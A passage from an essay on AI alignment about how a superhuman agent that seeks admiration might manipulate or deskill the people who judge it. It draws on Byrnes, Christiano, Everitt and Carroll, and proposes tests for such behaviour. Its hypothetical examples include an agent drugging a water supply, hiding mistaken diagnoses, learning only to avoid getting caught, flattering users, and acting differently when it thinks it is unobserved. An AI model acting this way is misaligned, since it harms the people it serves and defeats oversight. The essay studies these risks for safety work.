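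Sharma and colleagues do not treat lost skill or deference as harmful in itself. Someone with satellite navigation who forgets how to steer by the stars has lost nothing that matters to their freedom, and children rightly defer to their parents. Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that standard, Maria can't safely forget most of medicine, because she needs it to judge the agent.

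### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI plotting against them. They say economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. A state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers can't neglect them entirely. As AI takes over the work, that need disappears, and the systems can drift away from what people want. Drift in one system also speeds up drift in others. For example, companies that grow rich on AI labour can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Eventually people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens. The researchers say that making each AI do what its designers intend would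 not be enough to prevent this, and that they know of no convincing plan that would.

They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined its community usually died out with it. Machines that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves could keep a harmful idea going without people. People would probably welcome these machines, because an AI mentor or companion can offer more patience and affection than most people get from each other.

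A prestige-seeking agent would still need people for their admiration, but admiration requires much less of people than work does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states invested in public education partly because they needed capable workers and motivated soldiers. An agent that needed only admirers would not have this reason to educate people. It could keep them comfortable, sincere in their admiration and free to leave, while giving them no influence over anything except how it feels.

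The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks scenarios like this are unlikely to unfold as described. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that they treat technology as the force that drives history and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and their expectations can change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička expects sharp conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and many possible outcomes instead of one smooth decline.

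This is a good objection to anyone who treats the decline as a forecast. It is a bit unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the decline and coordinate against it. They answer that resistance in one system would face pressure from the others. The objection is also weaker in the case of an agent that people love. Jedlička mentions attachment and reactance, the urge to push back against pressure, among the forces that could redirect events. An agent that coerced nobody would cause plenty of attachment but little reactance.

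Even widespread dependence on the agent would not amount to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves that term for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If Maria and her colleagues could relearn to read scans, and the agent would step aside when they asked, they would only be out of practice. But both their influence and their chance of regaining it depend on the agent, and that chance depends on it more with every year that nobody practises.

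### Teachers whom nobody can fully judge

Admiring someone whose skill one can't judge is usually less dangerous than all this makes it sound. Nearly everyone who has learned a difficult skill learned it from someone they admired but couldn't judge. A first-year medical student can't tell a good surgeon from a very good one, but by the end of her training she can operate.

In Fiji, women learn useful food taboos for pregnancy and breastfeeding mainly from older relatives, but almost a quarter of those interviewed had also learned some from local "wise women", whose prestige rests partly on knowing about medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi also describe a study of four-person student groups, in which those who thought they knew little gave more help and commitment to members they saw as experts. Groups did better when the help went both ways.

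AI can teach people too. Contractor and Reyes mention a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had worked with an AI drafting assistant did better afterwards without it, though junior ones did not. A superhuman agent might be a better teacher than any person, because it could give every learner as much attention as they wanted, while a human expert with many learners has little time for each.

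One way learners can check a teacher they don't understand is to see whether they are improving. The apprentice in the hunting camp can't judge how good the hunter is, but she knows whether she brings home more meat than last year. That check works only if she sometimes hunts alone. Human teachers usually make sure their pupils work alone, because they will die or retire and someone has to take over. The agent will not retire, and no pupil will ever be good enough to replace it, so it would need some other reason to send Maria out on her own.

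### What an agent that wanted good judges would do

The agent has such a reason if it wants her admiration as evidence of its merit. One competent judge's admiration triples the odds that the agent is wise. Someone who has lost the skill to tell a wise agent from an unwise one might admire the wise one nine times out of ten and the unwise one eight times out of ten, so even five such admirers multiply the odds by only about 1.8. It would take more than nine of them to provide as much evidence as one competent judge.

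This agent would have reason to behave like a demanding teacher. It could ask Maria to write down her own diagnosis before it showed her its own, so that she stayed in practice and didn't just agree. It could offer hints when she wanted answers. Liu and colleagues similarly note that human mentors know when not to help. The agent would also avoid showing her how many other people admire it, since the players in the arrowhead experiment kept following popularity even when they could see the scores. Ideally it would not have sent the 40 mistakes to another hospital, but if it had, it would tell her about them.

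The agent might also argue with an admirer. Song and Yang (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss social questions with chatbots. Those whose chatbot consistently opposed them changed their opinions more, which the researchers take as a sign of openness, though the participants may just have been worn down. Those whose chatbot always agreed with them tended to be more agreeable in later conversations with other people, which would not help an agent looking for critics.

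All of this could reduce people's admiration for the agent. People in the sycophancy experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, and Song and Yang warn designers of a trade-off between helping people to change their minds and keeping their trust. Suppose Maria would give a rating of 8 to an agent that always gave her the answer and a 6 to one that made her work for it. An agent that only wanted high ratings would always give her the answer, but one that also wanted her to be a good judge would have to decide how many points it would give up to keep her competent.

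Even the best version of this motive may not protect most people. The agent can check most of its own work, so it needs outside judges only for the questions it can't settle alone. For those it might train a few thousand excellent critics and let everyone else forget what they knew. It would also choose what the critics learned, and teachers always pass on some of their own standards. A critic who had learned everything they knew about good diagnosis from the agent could be highly skilled and free to disagree, but still unable to think of how the agent might be wrong.

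## Choosing drives that protect admirers, and testing for failure

An agent that trains its own critics may pass its blind spots on to them, so a designer who wants to protect Maria can't rely on the agent's wish for good judges. Byrnes thinks the designer's best chance to influence a brain-like AGI is to write its reward function. The obvious way to stop such an agent from drugging people to win their admiration is to build it without a desire for admiration.

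### Leaving the prestige drive out

Byrnes partly agrees. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists status-seeking with teenage angst and bloodlust among the human traits that an AGI probably shouldn't have. He would also remove the pleasure people take in seeing enemies suffer and the urge to provoke them, which an engineer could do by making the agent treat everyone as a friend. This might backfire, because the brain circuit he proposes works by briefly simulating what another person feels, and leaving out a major human emotion could disrupt the simulation. If so, he suggests keeping a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

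The wish for admiration is harder to remove, because Byrnes traces both that wish and the pride people take in deserving admiration to Approval Reward. An engineer who deleted Approval Reward would remove both. The agent might still have Sympathy Reward, but Byrnes expects an agent driven by that alone to keep everybody on something like a heroin drip, so Maria would be drugged into bliss instead of into adoring the agent.

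Leaving out every social drive would remove the agent's reason to change Maria's opinion of it, and with it any reason to care what happens to her. Byrnes also sees some good in wanting real people's approval, such as a respect for democratic fairness. He would keep some of that desire and balance it against other motives, though he doesn't know the right balance.

### Letting people as they are now judge each action

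A designer who leaves the agent some desire for approval can change how the agent pursues it. Christiano's approval-directed agent takes whichever next action it predicts Maria would rate most highly if she thought about it at length. Christiano favors this design largely because of how it fails. If Maria is tired and rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work. An agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from her and resist correction.

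The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to both judges, so its decisions are no better than the weaker judge allows. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski asks whether anyone can trust the learned model of the human judge, and how such an agent could compete with one that plans ahead.

Suppose the agent considers a million actions, half of them bad, and its model of Maria wrongly gives top marks to one bad action in 10,000. That makes 50 bad actions with top marks. If only 10 good actions also have top marks and the agent picks one of the 60 at random, it picks a bad one five times in six. The model rarely makes this mistake, but the agent often acts on it because it searches for the highest ratings.

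The model could also learn the wrong concept, as Demski's bridge-building system might. "Whatever people labelled as bridge-building" fits that system's examples at least as well as the real concept does, and more examples of the same sort can't distinguish the two. Likewise, a model trained on Maria's ratings could learn "whatever Maria rated highly" instead of "what Maria thinks is good". Demski tentatively suggests asking people about made-up cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is judging anything. For that to work, the system would have to explain its concepts in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

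Maria's limited understanding matters even if the model of her is perfect. She would probably approve a proposal to send 40 scans to another hospital to even out the workload. She would object only if she knew that the agent had got all 40 wrong.

Alex, the man who wants to deserve his idol Hugh's approval, avoids this problem in a way a designer might copy. The Hugh he imagines knows everything Alex knows, including the trick. Byrnes points out that a physicist can try to live up to Jesus while working on string theory, which Jesus never assessed. The imagined judge has to understand whether the conduct is honest, but doesn't have to understand the physics. An agent's model of Maria might be able to judge the agent's honesty too, if the agent had to tell the model what it knew about the scans. But Alex tells his imagined Hugh the truth without anyone making him, and nobody knows how to build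 an agent that does the same.

### Choosing where pride comes from

Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" path, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is wonderful, so he learns about it and enjoys their approval, real or imagined. On the "desire-first" path, Bob simply loves wine. He comes to admire people who rave about it, and is then proud to be someone they would admire.

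Byrnes thinks Bob's own excitement may also affect his idea of what his listeners feel. He used to attribute this to people wrongly assuming that others share their tastes, an error that a clever agent would soon correct. He now leans towards an explanation that involves no false belief, though he is still quite uncertain. If that explanation is right, the effect would be more likely to last in a superhuman mind.

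An engineer who took the person-first path could choose whom the agent admires, for example with software that recognises particular people on video, but would have much less control over how the agent wins their approval. Suppose the agent talks to Maria 200 times and misleads her in 100 of the conversations, and she notices 30 times. The rule "mislead her and she'll be annoyed" is wrong 70 times, while the rule "get caught misleading her and she'll be annoyed" is never wrong. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he is pretty sure that an AI would learn the rule about getting caught first, in which case ending training early wouldn't fix the problem.

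Pride in being helpful has a similar weakness. Most people don't think it kind to keep arguing with someone who wants to drop the subject, so Byrnes expects an agent with an ordinary idea of helpfulness to end up flattering people.

He prefers the desire-first path, which starts from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives don't make an agent safe by themselves, since any capable agent wants to avoid confusion. He hopes they would grow into pride in being honest and sharing insights, as he believes they did in him. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Such an agent would presumably hate to be admired for a 1% error rate when its real rate was 5%, so it would tell Maria about the 40 mistakes.

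Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse. He designed it for an AI that advises people about the dangers of superintelligence, and it wouldn't fully protect admirers. Pride in honesty would keep the agent from deceiving Maria but not from altering her. The agent could announce that it was about to drug the water, answer every question accurately and then do it.

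The agent would also need to take pride in respecting people's wishes. Byrnes thinks compassion can become a source of pride in a similar way, because everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around. A superhuman agent might never learn this, since it would hardly need anyone's compassion.

### Removing the reward for influencing the judge

Another approach keeps the agent's wish for approval but changes which kinds of approval count. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of causes and effects to work out when an AI has a reason to influence something. In one example, a system recommends posts and scores a point for each click. Arrows run from the posts to the user's opinions and from those opinions to the clicks. Another arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. The system can have a reason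 to control anything on a path of arrows from its decision to its score, and the user's opinions are on one of those paths.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes tampering as requiring both the ability to influence something and a motive for doing so. A recommender system can influence users' opinions through the posts it shows them, and it has a motive to do so because those opinions affect what users click.

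The same diagram fits Maria if we replace posts with the agent's conduct, opinions with her standards, and clicks with her admiration. The agent can raise her admiration by making better diagnoses or by lowering her standards. Everitt and colleagues would remove the motive to change users' opinions by scoring the recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. Engineers might train that model on how people react to each post when they see it alone. An agent scored on how much the original Maria would admire its work would gain nothing by drugging her, but would still gain by finding more tumours.

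*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) draws a similar line, treating it as wrong to try to change users' preferences but fine to earn their loyalty with good service. In its simulation, ordinary recommenders gradually drew in predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. Recommenders trained without an incentive to change people's tastes changed them less, but the tastes still drifted. Accurate recommenders repeatedly show people the same topics, and in the simulation this was enough to make preferences drift faster. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to weaken Maria's judgement could still weaken it by giving her excellent answers every day.

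The approach can also fail through a variable that nobody thought to block. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that removing an incentive means little in practice if something else acts as a proxy. For example, engineers might stop rewarding the agent for changes in Maria's standards but still reward it for her good mood, which makes her less critical. Whether the approach works can also depend on how the engineers obtained the model of the original user. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes a plausible reading of the predicted-clicks design in which, because of how that model was obtained, the recommender still adapts to how people respond to its influence.

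### Which Maria should judge

Using the original Maria as the judge can also go wrong, though it looks like the safe choice, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compare eight rules for whose preferences an AI should serve when it can change those preferences. In one example, a recommender can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy post at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. By the third post, a recommender that adds up his ratings as he gives them has gained from converting him.

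Judging by his first opinion would prevent this. But the researchers also describe Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he had it. An AI that serves Derek's original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. If Maria had dreamed at 20 of becoming the agent's devoted disciple, an agent that served her 20-year-old self would make her one.

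The table applies all eight rules to the drug in the water supply.

| Who judges | Would the agent drug Maria? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maria as she is at each moment | Yes, if it plans far enough ahead | One bad rating now buys many good ones later |
| Maria at the end | Yes | Her earlier opinions count for nothing |
| Maria at the start | Not if she objected then | It holds her to wishes she may outgrow |
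| Maria as she would have become without the agent | Not if that Maria would object | It can't help her grow beyond that |
| Maria at each moment, provided the agent doesn't change how she develops | No | It may have almost nothing left to do |
| Maria now, looking only one step ahead | Not while she objects | It would still flatter her if that pleased her at once |
| One version of Maria that the designers consider correct | It depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
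| Every Maria the agent could bring about, each of whom must do at least as well as if the agent did nothing | No | One objection can block everything |

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule themselves. It allows the agent to influence Maria if every version of her would welcome the influence, as with good teaching. They admit that in many settings the only plan that passes is doing nothing. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable. An agent that could turn Maria into almost anyone could turn her into someone who objects to medicine, and the rule would then forbid it to diagnose tumours.

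They conclude that there may be no single right answer, and take some comfort in seeing that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. But human helpers can't rewrite the people they help, as a superhuman agent might be able to.

### If nobody could ever catch the agent

The pessimist objects to every design that relies on honesty, arguing that an agent nobody could catch would have nothing to hold it back. The optimist points to Byrnes's pride in being honest, and also replies that fear of exposure is nothing like kindness, because a ruthless agent that feared exposure would wait until it had a very good plan.

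One reader of Byrnes's notes proposes making AIs so averse to risk that they would choose a modest, guaranteed reward over a gamble on seizing power. That could restrain an agent that might lose the gamble, but it wouldn't stop one from putting the drug in the water supply, because the drug is certain to work. Byrnes also points out that a guaranteed reward would tempt a risk-averse agent to tell people what they want to hear.

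His fullest answer is a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a deal each day. On the first day, if he presses a button, an alien he will never meet gets a speck of dust in its eye, and Omega prevents 100,000 people from catching HIV. The deals get steadily worse until, on the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He says he wouldn't press it then, even though nobody would ever know.

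An AI rewarded only for what engineers see it do, like the robot with the reward button, would learn from small unnoticed breaches to try larger ones. Byrnes doesn't learn the same lesson, because even when the deal is secret, thinking about the aliens' suffering hurts him as immediately as stubbing his toe.

He suggests that the feeling doesn't wear off because the brain adjusts it only when other people are present. Years of unobserved opportunities therefore don't teach people that they could cheat an absent friend without consequences. If he is right, an agent's pride could last even if the agent became extremely powerful, as long as its reward responded to what it was thinking and unobserved cheating never retrained it.

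The mechanism is a hypothesis, and human history is less encouraging than the thought experiment. A commenter on the essay objects that for most of history people had few qualms about slavery, even when they lived alongside slaves. So a feeling that persists even when a betrayal would stay secret may still not extend to everyone, and an agent that could not betray Maria might not care about her colleague.

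### Whether to keep updating the agent's values

Byrnes's answer depends on adjusting the agent's feelings only at certain times, which leads to a problem he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He thinks a brain-like AGI would have two learning processes. One learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other adjusts what the agent wants based on how rewarding things turn out to be.

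If the second process never stops, the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human approval, the agent could eventually learn that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families. A prestige-seeker's desires could also go wrong more gently. If its admirers gradually became easier to please, their reactions would retrain its pride, and after some years it would be sincerely proud of work that would once have embarrassed it.

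If engineers stop the second process, the agent's desires stay fixed while its understanding of the world keeps changing. For example, an agent might learn in training to feel bad about drugging people, and a century later be able to write a song that makes anyone who hears it adore the agent. Its bad feeling about drugging people may or may not extend to using the song.

A person in that position would think about the song from several angles and see how each one felt. Byrnes warns that because we consult our own moral feelings whenever we use ideas such as "human flourishing", those ideas seem easier to extend to new cases than they are. An AI without such feelings might extend those ideas very strangely. The same commenter replies that current language models already seem to reason about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions they picked up in training, and Byrnes's argument doesn't rule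 this out.

The agent, rather than the engineers, might decide whether its desires change. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes, and an agent could similarly avoid experiences that might change its desires. This would preserve a bad agent's plans for Maria as well as a good agent's respect for her.

Byrnes leans against locking in the agent's values, and here too he would mostly let the agent keep learning and trust it to look ahead and protect the values it cares about. For a prestige-seeker, this makes independent judges more important, because an agent that keeps learning from its admirers will be only as good as their reactions train it to be.

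### What a judge could look for

Byrnes says his plan still lacks protocols for testing its assumptions. Researchers could nevertheless try some useful tests on today's models.

The most useful test might be to check whether an agent still prefers informed critics when flatterers are cheaper. Testers could give it a budget in a simulated world, let it buy the attention of critics who notice its mistakes or flatterers who praise everything, and keep lowering the price of flattery. If the agent switches once a flatterer costs a twentieth as much as a critic, it values the flatterer's praise at about a twentieth of the critic's. In the earlier model, which used invented numbers, engineered admirers gave the agent a thousand times as much value for the same resources as admirers left free. A test that stopped at a price ratio of 20 to 1 would therefore pass many agents that would later replace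 everybody. Language models already serve as cheap audiences in experiments, so testers could easily try much higher ratios.

Developers could also plant errors in work that only the agent will see again and check whether it reports them. They could compare how it treats gullible and sceptical users, since the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did well on standard sycophancy tests while manipulating the 2% of users who were susceptible.

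Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person changes with the system and how they would have changed without it. This definition suggests an experiment on real people. Researchers could give an AI assistant to a random half of a group of doctors. A year later, all the doctors would grade the same set of diagnoses, some of them wrong, without knowing who had made them. If the doctors with the assistant graded the wrong diagnoses more generously than the other doctors did, the assistant would have lowered their standards, whether or not it had an incentive to.

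Demski's made-up cases would help distinguish an agent that cares about good work from one that cares about ratings. Testers could ask it to choose between a hospital where patients recover and nobody rates the agent, and one where fewer recover and everyone praises it. A language model can easily name the right hospital, so choosing it should require the agent to give up something, such as part of its budget.

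Good results would still be weak evidence about a more powerful agent, because influence takes both ability and motive. A system that can't alter Maria's brain will leave it alone whatever its motives. Testers can put a pretend drug in a simulated water supply, but the system may treat it as pretend.

Nobody can properly test how an agent behaves when it is certain that no one will find out. Suppose it cheats only when it puts the chance of discovery below one in a million. Testers learn from a test only if they can find out what the agent did, so a clever agent would seldom be that certain during one. Engineers might do better by looking inside the agent for its concepts of people's feelings. Byrnes's plan may depend on finding and labelling such concepts anyway, though he sees problems with that too.

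Tests also can't cover entirely new situations. Byrnes points out that asking a language model about strange future technologies doesn't solve this, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the model's training data already includes many such cases. He compares a truly new situation to today's world as an ancient Egyptian would see it.

No one can test the pride of a brain-like AGI until one exists. Humans are the closest substitute, and Byrnes wants to compare personality research with his account of social drives to learn why some adults care about the truth and others about telling people what they want to hear. He suspects the difference lies largely in how strong each inborn drive is. If so, engineers would have some idea of which drive strengths to copy. They still wouldn't know whether those strengths would have the same effect in an agent that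 could rewrite its admirers' minds, because no human has ever been able to do that.
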